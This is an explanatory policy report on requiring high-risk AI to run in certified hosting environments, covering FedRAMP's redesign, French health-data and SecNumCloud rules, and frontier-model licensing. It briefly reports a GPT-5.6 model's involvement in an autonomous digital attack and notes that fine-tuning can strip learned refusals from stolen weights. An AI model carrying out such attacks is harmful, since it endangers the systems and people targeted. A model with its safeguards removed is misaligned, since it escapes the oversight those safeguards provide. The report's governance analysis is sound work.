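# Requiring high-risk AI to run in certified hosting environments

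## What a hosting requirement for AI would control

A hosting requirement is a legal rule that a given AI model, or a given use of one, may run only in a certified hosting environment. The hosting environment is the facility, hardware, software and staff that store and run the model. Certification is a formal finding, after an assessment, that the environment meets a stated standard. Governments already do something similar for some kinds of data and some customers. For example, the FedRAMP program authorizes cloud services for US federal agencies. Applying the idea to AI models because they are themselves dangerous is newer and still mostly a proposal.

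Suppose a company trains a general model that turns out to be very good at virology. The model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and it could also help researchers design vaccines. The regulator lets the company deploy it, but only in data centers that have passed an official security assessment. How much the regulator gains from this depends on who controls each step between the stored model and the person using it.

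### From stored weights to a user's request

The company stores the model as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers learned in training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of producing the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and costs have risen since. Copying the files costs almost nothing, and running the model costs far less than training it. Many more people could therefore misuse a finished model than could build one, which is the main reason to care where the weights are.

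Suppose the company rents space in a certified data center from a cloud provider and uploads the weights there. The provider looks after the building, the guards, the network and the hardware. The company manages its own accounts and decides which employees can read the files. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes this split as usual in cloud computing and stresses that good security on the provider's side is of little use if the customer is careless.

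When the service starts, software loads the weights into the memory of AI chips. The model is then ready for inference (running a trained model to produce outputs). Suppose a vaccine researcher in another city types a question. The company's software checks her account, perhaps screens the text, and passes it to the model. The chips compute an answer, which the software may also screen before sending it out of the building to her.

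| Step | Who controls it | Would a security assessment of the facility reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Cloud provider (building, hardware, network) and company (accounts, permissions) | Yes, at least the provider's part |
| Running the model | The same two | Yes, at least the provider's part |
| Accepting or refusing a request | The company | Only if the standard includes account checks and screening |
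| Acting on the answer | The user | No |

If the company owns the data center, the first three rows belong to a single firm.

All this assumes a closed-weight model, one whose developer keeps the weights and lets others use it only through a service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so each user can run it in a different hosting environment. Developers can also make a new model from an existing one by fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further, which usually costs far less than the original training. Distillation trains another model on the existing model's outputs.

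Anderljung and colleagues describe a 2023 case that involved nearly all of these. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Later research suggested that the imitation fell well short of the original. But the Stanford group did not need OpenAI's weights, so securing OpenAI's servers would not have stopped them.

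### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Laws and policy papers use the phrase "high-risk AI" for two different things. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law of 2024, it describes a use. Software that sorts job applications or scores people for loans is high-risk because its output can affect whether someone gets a job or a loan, though the model inside may be small and ordinary. In the virology example, the risk lies in the model itself, whatever its customers use it for. Anderljung and colleagues proposed separate rules for such "frontier" models partly because rules for particular sectors, such as power grids or policing, don't cover users outside regulated sectors, including criminals.

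The effect of a hosting requirement depends heavily on whether the rule defines high risk by use or by capability. A hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly will do so even in a secure facility, so a hosting requirement would protect little beyond the applicants' files. With a dangerously capable model, theft of the weights is itself one of the harms to prevent. A rule about uses would also let the same model run anywhere for other purposes, while a rule about capability would have to cover every copy.

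Capability is harder to write into law, however, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do before testing it, and sometimes not even afterward. Most proposals instead use the amount of computation used in training. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, which Heim and colleagues equate to roughly 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it becomes outdated as smaller models become more capable. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for government approval of frontier models, gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters (weights). In late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters beat it on a standard test of knowledge.

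### Custody and use limits

Three questions decide what a hosting requirement achieves in any particular case:

1. Does the rule cover this model?
2. Do the weights stay in the certified facility?
3. Does the facility enforce limits on how people use the model?

Custody is control over where a model's weights are and who can copy them. A use limit restricts who may use a model or for what purpose, wherever it runs. Either can fail without the other, but people easily confuse them because a developer that serves a model from its own machines normally has custody and also sets the terms of use.

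Suppose the vaccine researcher is an impostor who opened her account in the name of an invented biotech firm. She asks the questions a real researcher would ask but uses the answers for another purpose. The use limit has then failed, even though the weights have not moved, every lock has worked, and the data center meets the standard for its certificate.

If an employee steals a copy of the model's weights, whoever runs that copy runs it without the company's account checks and screening, because those are in the company's software, not in the weights. The model may also have learned in training to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can remove much of that. Keeping the weights secure therefore makes it possible to limit how the model is used, but the company still has to impose those limits.

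Enforcing use limits also requires knowledge that a security assessor does not have. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the harm in an output may depend almost entirely on context, since the same copywriting skill serves a company's internal newsletter and a propaganda campaign. Someone has to judge the customer, and perhaps the requests.

Cloud providers are poorly placed to control which AI models their customers run. Heim and colleagues found that, as of 2024, cutting off a customer's account was "highly feasible", and providers do it routinely. But providers could not block a particular model without inspecting the customer's code or data, which they do only when they must to keep the system healthy or when the law compels them. (Attestation, a signed report from hardware stating which hardware and software are running, might change this.) So in a rented data center, the firm that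 holds the certificate may not know which model is running there, let alone what people are asking it. This also makes it hard to notice a model running somewhere it should not.

### How the idea developed

The proposal to license frontier models came before any detailed proposal about where they should run. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies suggested that governments might require a license to deploy a frontier model widely. A developer would get and keep the license by showing that it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it.

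They doubted that a deployment license would be enough, since companies use their models internally before release and a thief can take the weights during that time. A further license for development could therefore require security against theft. One of their precedents, the US Federal Select Agent Program, comes close to a hosting requirement. It requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspection.

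The group considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities and said that imposing it on the models of 2023 could have been excessive. It warned that rules written too early might reflect a poor understanding of the technology and be hard to change, that regulators without enough expertise might be captured by the companies they oversee, and that compliance costs could entrench the largest firms. It also conceded that its definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for a regulation.

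The effectiveness of a licensing rule depends on how well compliance can be checked. A year later, Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use compute providers, the firms that supply large-scale computing power, as intermediaries, much as they use banks to combat money laundering. Providers would secure the models, record how much computing power each customer used, verify what customers reported, and enforce the rules by cutting off those who broke them. For example, a provider might refuse to run an unlicensed model. Heim and colleagues thought that governments might need to license the providers too, as they license operators of critical infrastructure.

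They themselves judged providers' ordinary security measures sufficient against opportunistic attackers, if customers also did their share, but not against well-resourced and persistent experts, who are presumably the attackers most interested in a frontier model. Many leading developers also run their own data centers or have close financial ties to a provider, which leaves no independent intermediary and gives both sides a reason to collude. Customers can move to countries with laxer rules. The methods for recognizing AI work from the outside suit large-scale training and inference, so a stolen model that serves a dozen people would probably look like any other small rental.

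*Certified Safe* combines the two strands and is the closest of the three proposals to a hosting requirement. It proposes a Federal AI Administration that would work much as the US aviation regulator does when it certifies a new type of aircraft. Developers would have to apply for authorization before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the application would have to cover the security of the training sites. The regulator could assess each data center as part of the application, or certify it in advance up to a certain security level. The levels would depend on the attacks a site could withstand, from moderate efforts to operations by state cyber agencies. Similar requirements would apply wherever the developer planned to store or host the model.

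After training and testing, the regulator would issue a "model deployment card" listing the conditions for deployment, and any other deployment would be illegal. The same card could set security requirements for the sites that house or serve the model and require monitoring, human oversight and a way to shut the model down. Inspectors would visit afterwards, and the regulator could fine the developer or withdraw approval.

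The main difficulties are enforcing the requirement and proving that a model is safe. A developer might use a model covertly inside the company, leave out the required safeguards, deploy a different model from the one the regulator examined, or falsify test results. Nobody yet has a complete list of what a developer must show to prove a model safe, or reliable experiments for each item. If cheaper training methods push many more models over the threshold, the regulator may not be able to keep up.

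### The law in December 2026

No such agency exists. As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the EU AI Act has a general rule confining dangerously capable models to certified facilities, although a 2025 US export rule briefly imposed a similar restriction, on paper, for certain model weights.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act also has a category for the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models in this category must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. That duty extends to the data center, but neither set of rules limits providers to facilities with a particular certificate.

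In the United States, Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing before release in June 2026. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July, would make a version of this testing compulsory. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, including the weights and the software needed to run it. They would also have to enter the model in a public registry. Failing to provide access could cost them at least $100,000 a day. The bill would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on seriously dangerous tasks, which is broader than a compute threshold.

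It would not, however, require government approval or oblige anyone to fix what the agency found. On this account, it also would not restrict where the model runs afterwards. The developer would need a secure way to hand over its most valuable files. A companion bill would offer a tax break to AI data centers that earn a green-building certificate. King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

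Leading AI companies have instead proposed a self-regulatory organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms. The new organization would oversee safety standards for developing frontier models. The law firm King & Spalding mentioned reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had engaged with the industry on the idea. As the firm describes it, the proposal does not address where a model runs.

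The New York State Legislature's proposed *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* goes furthest towards licensing. It would forbid anyone to operate a high-risk system in the state without a license. Its definition of "high-risk" mixes the term's two meanings. It begins with capabilities that can cause significant harm, then lists functions such as guiding vehicles or diagnosing patients. Licensees would have to keep logs for ten years and be able to shut the system down. If the code is public, the platform hosting it would count as the operator.

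The bill includes a kind of custody rule that would forbid developers to "uncontain" a high-risk system, meaning to let its source code spread so widely that nobody can practically control its use. Doing so willfully would be a felony. The definition refers to source code, and weights are not obviously source code, so a court might have to decide whether leaking them counts. The bill doesn't require certified data centers, but it would let New York's secretary of state set special requirements by regulation for systems that pose a risk to state or national security, presumably including a hosting requirement.

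## FedRAMP: cloud authorization for US federal agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which protects government data, is the closest thing the United States has to a working hosting requirement. Since 2011, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has required federal agencies to use FedRAMP when they approve a cloud service. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program. Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services separately, and agencies could interpret the same security requirement differently. Now they can share one assessment. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022.

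FedRAMP binds federal agencies. A company can host its products wherever it likes for other customers, even if it also sells those products to the government. The Pentagon also requires its contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards. FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, and classified networks have separate approvals.

### One AI service from application to daily use

Suppose a company sells a chat assistant that searches and summarizes documents, and the Department of Labor wants its staff to use it on complaints about workplace injuries. The traditional route starts with an impact level, which depends on how much harm would follow if outsiders read the data, altered it or made it unavailable. *Cloud Security* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, describes three levels: low for limited harm,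 moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. The high level is typical of police, emergency, financial and health systems, and the 2025 export rule also used it for model weights. Injury complaints would probably be moderate, the level of about 76% of the authorizations in use in April 2023.

The required level depends on the data an agency puts into the system, not on the model's abilities. For example, a model that could help design a pathogen would need only the low level if an agency used it to proofread public web pages.

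Each level has a set of controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy measures published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The catalog has 20 families, including access control, personnel security, physical protection, incident response and supply chain risk. A control might require a limit on failed logins, a record of visitors to the building, or regular tests of backups. The company writes a system security plan that explains how it meets each control in its set.

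The company then hires and pays an accredited firm, called a third-party assessment organization (3PAO), to test whether the controls are in place. The 3PAO reports its findings, and the company lists the remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them.

Labor reviews this package. If it accepts the risk, it issues an authority to operate, its own permission to use the service. FedRAMP also reviews the package and lists the service as authorized in a public marketplace. The Department of Education could then reuse the package without a new assessment, but it would have to issue its own authority to operate. FedRAMP renamed its approval in 2026 because the two sounded so alike. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now grants "certification", and only agencies authorize. The new rules also replace the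 impact levels with classes A to D and call the 3PAO an "independent assessor".

Continuous monitoring begins after approval. The company regularly sends its agency customers vulnerability scans and other security reports, which they are supposed to review. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies fully carried out this monitoring for three of the systems. Most agencies had a plan but did not always review what the company sent. GAO cautions against generalizing from such a small sample, although its 2023 audit of four other agencies found similar gaps.

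### The 20x redesign

FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "a program operating in crisis" at the start of the 2025 fiscal year. Final authorization through the traditional route was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and only about 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. A provider also needed an agency sponsor, which was hard to find for a company without federal customers.

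In March 2025 GSA announced a replacement called FedRAMP 20x. Providers no longer need a sponsor and apply to FedRAMP directly. They also write fewer descriptions of their controls and instead supply evidence for "Key Security Indicators", much of it from automated checks. For example, a company that once wrote a page about how it encrypts stored files might now run a program that reads the encryption setting on every storage server and reports any that are wrong. The company could easily run it every day, whereas a written description could be out of date within weeks.

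FedRAMP tested the new process in two pilots. The first, for the low level, received 26 complete applications between May and August 2025, and FedRAMP's *Timeline* lists an initial 12 authorizations. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, reviewers finished only 13 of the applications during the pilot, so the gap between 26 and 12 mostly reflects their workload. The second pilot, for the moderate level, produced an initial eight authorizations from 14 applications by March 2026. It was open only to services that had passed the first pilot, AI products that FedRAMP had prioritized, and certain security tools.

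FedRAMP opened 20x to all providers in the summer of 2026 under the new rules. The old agency route closes in June 2027, according to *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026).

It is hard to say how much faster the new process is. GSA said in August 2025 that it cut the timeline "from months to a few weeks". *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026), published in FedTech, a magazine owned by an IT reseller, gives under two months for pilot participants. Both figures may exclude the time a company spends preparing.

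### The priority track for AI

In August 2025 FedRAMP began moving some AI services to the front of the line. The track is for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria:

- The service has the features large organizations expect, such as single sign-on, permissions by job role and usage analytics.
- The provider guarantees to keep customers' data separate and protected. If a model trains on a customer's data, nothing from that training leaves the customer's environment without permission.
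- At least five of the 24 largest agencies want the service, or the council of federal chief information officers recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's standing purchasing contract.
- The provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months of joining the track.

ChatGPT Enterprise joined the list in early September 2025, and OpenAI planned to have authorization at the low level by early November. A government shutdown then stopped most of the work from October 1 to mid-November. In December, FedRAMP (2025) expected three AI services to reach the low level in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface on April 27, nearly eight months after ChatGPT Enterprise joined the list. That is much shorter than the old one to two years, but much longer than "a few weeks".

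By early November 2026, the search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a full Class C certification under FedRAMP 20x. The counts below come from *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) and exclude services that qualified by the older route.

| Class | Former level | Full 20x certifications | 20x pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (a new entry class) | 7 | None listed |
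| B | Low | None | 12, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | 1 (Perplexity) | About 14, including ChatGPT |
| D | High | None | None |

Nearly 100 more products had started the process, including one from Anthropic. In October FedRAMP published draft requirements for a pilot of Class D, the top class, but an AI company that wants that class still has to take the older route.

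### What the assessors examine

Under FedRAMP's current guidance, assessors determine whether the provider implemented what it documented and whether the implementation produces the intended results. They inspect configurations, watch processes in operation, test the results and interview engineers. For the Labor Department's chat assistant, they might check who can read stored conversations or how quickly the company fixes a known flaw.

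The guidance does not require anyone to test the model's behavior, such as whether the assistant invents facts, treats some complainants worse than others or explains how to make a nerve agent. If the company listed a content filter among its security measures, an assessor would presumably check that the filter was running. But FedRAMP leaves each agency to decide whether a service suits the job.

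A company can therefore change the model without restarting authorization. In April 2026 the most capable model in OpenAI's FedRAMP environment was GPT-5.5, and the company said it would add features by notifying FedRAMP and its customers of significant changes. In August agencies gained access to the newer GPT-5.6 models through the same authorized product, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). One of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack a few weeks earlier.

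This makes sense for a program that protects agencies' data, since the accounts, servers and encryption can stay the same when the model changes, but it would be a serious gap in a rule about dangerous capabilities. *Certified Safe* avoids this gap by tying approval to a particular model.

FedRAMP also protects only the copy of a model's weights inside the authorized environment. OpenAI serves its commercial customers outside that environment, often with the same models, so a thief could try to steal the weights there. The FedRAMP authorization would remain valid after such a theft, because the government's data would still be safe.

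### Agencies that ignore the rule

An agency that uses an unauthorized cloud service mostly risks criticism from auditors. In GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of 24 agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP. One was using 90 unauthorized services, and the other 14 were using 157 between them. In the same report, 31 of 47 cloud providers also said that agencies had used their services without FedRAMP authorization in fiscal year 2017.

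By the last quarter of 2022, nine agencies were still reporting unauthorized services, while 14 reported none. The nine included GSA, which runs FedRAMP. The drop from 15 to nine may not be real, because the first number comes from a survey and the second from routine reports that GAO considered incomplete. Agencies told GAO that some unauthorized services met agency-specific needs and that others were older than FedRAMP.

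In 2019 GAO urged OMB to monitor agencies and hold them accountable. In 2023 OMB and GSA designed a process for reporting on each agency and requiring it to start authorization for any unauthorized service. They had not fully implemented it when GAO reported in January 2024. GAO does not mention fines or any power to shut down an unauthorized service.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, alleging that she had misled agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform and hidden its defects from assessors. She pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Accenture.

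### Microsoft's government clouds

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and read messages at about 25 organizations, including US agencies. According to Lewis Silkin's *US Cyber Safety Review Board recommends specific actions* (2024), they used forged authentication tokens. Servers accept such tokens as proof that a user has already logged in. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to CIO Dive. The government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The board also blamed a series of avoidable errors and a security culture that needed an overhaul, according to passages quoted in Schneier's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024).

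The victims included users of GCC, a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized. A capable state-backed group can therefore get into an authorized cloud, though we can't judge from one break-in whether authorized clouds are safer than others. If the cloud hosted an AI service, an intruder with a forged token could read an agency's conversations with the model and use it as an employee would, without touching the weights.

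By then, FedRAMP had spent three years reviewing GCC High, a more secure version meant for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reconstructed that review in March 2026 from internal documents and interviews. The Justice Department had approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020 and sent the package to FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through the system and where Microsoft encrypted it. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have the detail they wanted. In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft to start over.

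Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and a new FedRAMP director reopened the case in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized it anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. Its reviewers noted that refusing authorization would affect several agencies already using the product.

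Agencies could use GCC High during the review. The longer the review took, the more they depended on the product and the harder it became to refuse authorization. A regulator that let companies deploy an AI model while it inspected their data centers could also find it hard to refuse certification.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible, and that its authorized products met the requirements. John Bergin, who handled the review for the company, said FedRAMP had never given it a standard for the diagrams. The reviewers said they had supplied a template, and that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail. Microsoft also said it had made redesign and stronger isolation security priorities across the company since 2023.

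GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP had been significantly reformed since 2020 and that its job was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to judge for themselves. A 2024 White House memorandum had called for FedRAMP to do more, including rigorous reviews of providers' complex systems and encryption. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade, and agencies often lack the staff to do thorough reviews themselves.

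Justice Department officials later learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain its systems, including GCC High. The security plan that Microsoft gave the department did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft said it had told department officials about them before 2020, and it has since stopped using them on government systems. A hosting rule for model weights would need to catch this kind of omission, because the people who maintain a system may be able to copy what is on it.

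### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Microsoft paid two firms, first Coalfire and then Kratos, to assess GCC High. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms had privately admitted they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence if they were unwilling to put them in a report. Kratos denied that it would approve a product it could not fully vet and said Microsoft had supplied all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to comment. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

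GSA says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. The best evidence on that comes from pollution auditing. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire certified auditors to measure their pollution. The rules already limited how long an auditor could serve the same factory, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. Yet an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that auditors were not taking all of them.

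The experiment covered 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned auditors at random.
2. They paid them a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 80%. Auditors reported more truthfully at factories in the new system than at their other clients, so the improvement did not come from picking better auditors. Those factories also polluted less.

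Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries. Cloud security is harder to check than smoke or wastewater, because an engineer can repeat a pollution measurement two weeks later, but no instrument measures how secure a data center is. American security firms may also have more to lose from a scandal than the auditors in Gujarat did. Still, FedRAMP lets providers choose and pay their assessors, and it relies largely on accreditation and the threat of losing it, the same safeguards that failed in Gujarat.

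FedRAMP's own review is the closest it comes to repeating an assessment. The review of GCC High worked in that the reviewers noticed what was missing, but they then approved the product for other reasons. Better-paid or more independent assessors could not have prevented that approval.

FedRAMP planned to assess the first prioritized AI services itself, its first time acting as the assessor. This removes the payment problem, but the same small office was also promoting and certifying the services. In the December 2025 letter announcing the approvals expected in January, FedRAMP's director noted that OMB expected agencies to adopt such tools rapidly.

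Assessors may now advise a provider on improving its security while they assess it, as long as they report disagreements plainly. In the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) found that assessors liked the collaborative approach but were unsure how deeply to test, and the new rules do not settle this.

### Cost, delay and small providers

FedRAMP authorization is expensive, but its exact cost is unknown. Eight providers gave GAO estimates for 2020 to 2022 that ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. These estimates did not all cover the same expenses. One provider reported about $367,000 for its assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million for its assessor, staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. Agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service ranged from $12,000 to $706,000.

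In return, many agencies can use the same assessment. In April 2023 FedRAMP had 300 authorized services, and the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorizations to use them, or about five per service. Without a shared package, a provider with five agency customers might have gone through five separate reviews, although the later ones would probably have cost less than the first. Almost half of the agencies in GAO's 2019 survey said the program had improved the security of their data.

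The costs fall hardest on small companies. A large cloud provider can spread $3 million over thousands of customers, but a startup may have to spend it before winning a federal contract. Dropping the sponsor requirement removes one of the main barriers, and automated evidence should reduce the paperwork. However, the AI priority track requires either demand from five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's chief information officers, which favors companies that agencies already know. A small AI company can still apply through the ordinary 20x process, where it competes with thousands of potential applicants for review by the same two dozen employees.

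## France and the EU: health data and sovereign cloud rules

Unlike FedRAMP, France's hosting requirement binds private companies as well as the state. Under Article L1111-8 of the Public Health Code, anyone who hosts personal health data on someone else's behalf needs an HDS certificate (*hébergeur de données de santé*, or health data host). The article covers data that hospitals, doctors and others collect during prevention, diagnosis, care or social support. The requirement applies to any kind of organization that hosts such data, according to G_NIUS's *Healthcare data hosting (HDS)*, a government guide for digital health companies.

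### What the HDS certificate covers

The health ministry used to authorize hosts. Since July 2018, private certification bodies have assessed them instead, according to France's digital health agency, the Agence du Numérique en Santé (2021). COFRAC, the national accreditation body, accredits the assessors.

According to the rules of one assessor, LSTI (2025), the audit builds on ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows ISO 27001 identifies the risks to its information, chooses measures against them and checks regularly that the measures work. HDS adds requirements for health data. Another assessor, LNE, describes two certificates, one for buildings and hardware and the other for software platforms, virtual servers, day-to-day operation and backups.

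The current version of the standard also requires hosts to disclose non-European laws that could force them to transfer data. The Agence du Numérique en Santé (2026) says the aim is to let customers make an informed choice. Hosts subject to such laws can still be certified.

Hosting health data without a certificate is a crime in France. An individual risks three years in prison and a €45,000 fine, and the National Law Review gives the maximum fine for a company as €225,000. That is a small amount for a large cloud provider, so the prison term and the loss of hospital customers probably deter more. Prosecutions seem to be rare, or at least little publicized.

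Certification partly replaces government inspection. Article L1111-8, in the translation by French Business Law, places health data hosts under the supervision of state inspectors but exempts those with a certificate. The data protection regulator can still investigate certified hosts, but an assessor that the host hires does the main routine check, much as in FedRAMP.

### A hospital with a diagnostic model

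A private hospital in France that uses an AI model to read chest scans alongside patients' records needs no HDS certificate if it runs the model on its own servers, because it is not hosting the data for anyone else. According to a guide from the software company Reconnect, hospitals that manage their own health information systems are exempt. The exemption applies even though a hospital's own servers may be much less secure than those in a certified data center.

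If the hospital subscribes to a startup's online service instead, the records leave the building and the requirement applies. The startup would normally rent space from a certified host chosen from an official list. The data center's owner needs the certificate for physical infrastructure, and whoever runs the virtual servers and backups needs the other one. The startup may need its own certificate if it does some of that work itself. If it sends records to a second AI company that summarizes and stores them, that company may count as a host too.

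A startup can develop its product on invented records in any data center. According to G_NIUS, a company needs a certified host as soon as it starts processing real patients' data.

An HDS auditor might check who can open the records and whether the backups work. The audit doesn't cover whether the model misses tumors, which falls under other laws, including those on medical devices. The startup could presumably replace the model with a newer one on the same servers and keep its certificate.

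### Foreign legal demands

Suppose the host is the French subsidiary of an American cloud company, and a US prosecutor wants one patient's records. The prosecutor gets a warrant from a US judge and serves it on the parent company. An administrator then copies the file using ordinary access rights, without a break-in or a failure of any control the auditor tested.

The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to comply with demands for data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not recognize a foreign court order unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company subject to both laws may therefore have to break one to obey the other.

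On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft examines each demand, contests unfounded ones and tries to redirect US authorities to the customer.

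Amazon's cloud division gave a similar reply that summer. It said that since 2020, when it began reporting the figure, no demand had led it to give the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. It pointed out that the CLOUD Act also applies to European companies that do business in the United States.

These answers suggest that disclosures are rare. But they also mean that customers depend on the company's conduct and on US courts, and a security assessment can't verify either. Customers can encrypt stored data with keys the host never holds, but ordinary processors must decrypt the data before a model can use it.

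An American cloud provider could presumably also receive a demand for a European developer's model weights, if it stored them.

### SecNumCloud

France's stricter standard, SecNumCloud, is meant to rule out foreign demands by limiting who can own and run the service. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants approval, which it calls "qualification". The current version, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), mainly added protection against non-European law.

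A qualified provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. No single company from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its shares or votes, and all such companies together may hold no more than 39%. An American company can therefore invest in a qualified provider or license software to it, but can't own it.

Other requirements cover the provider's staff and how it delivers the service. According to an ANSSI leaflet, the protection from foreign law relies partly on isolating the provider's systems and restricting who may work on them. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* says that hosting, support and administration must keep customers' data within France or the European Economic Area. That rule would probably have ruled out Microsoft's use of engineers in China to help maintain its US government cloud.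 Evaluators work from a grid that lists the minimum checks for each requirement, which should leave less doubt about how deeply to test than FedRAMP's new rules do.

ANSSI describes a SecNumCloud-qualified service as robust against "the most common" cyberattacks. A frontier model's weights would need a tougher standard, because state agencies might try to steal them.

France's 2024 SREN law requires operators that process sensitive data to use cloud providers with sovereignty guarantees, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*. They must ensure that nobody can access the data or its processing from a country outside the European legal framework. The law mainly targets state bodies and their agencies, and it covers data whose exposure could endanger public order, public safety, people's health or lives, or intellectual property. Providers usually show that they qualify through SecNumCloud,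 which private companies can choose voluntarily.

The French government does not recognize Germany's C5 catalog as equivalent to SecNumCloud. It said so in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, after the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency commented on Amazon's European cloud. The government also said that any provider, including Amazon, must pass a SecNumCloud evaluation to qualify in France.

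### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub is a state-backed platform that gathers French health data for research, including a copy of the main national database. In 2019 the government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud to host it without a competitive tender. Microsoft had the HDS certificate, so the choice met the hosting requirement. Critics objected that US law applied to Microsoft.

In 2020 the health minister, Olivier Véran, promised to move to a new technical solution within 18 months, favoring European companies. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset because of the reach of US law, but in December 2023 it allowed Microsoft to host some health insurance data. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament protested that French companies could have hosted the data without the risk of foreign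 interference.

The government finally held a tender, and in April 2026 the platform chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad. Leo Marchandon reported that the new system should be running between late 2026 and early 2027, more than four years after Véran's deadline.

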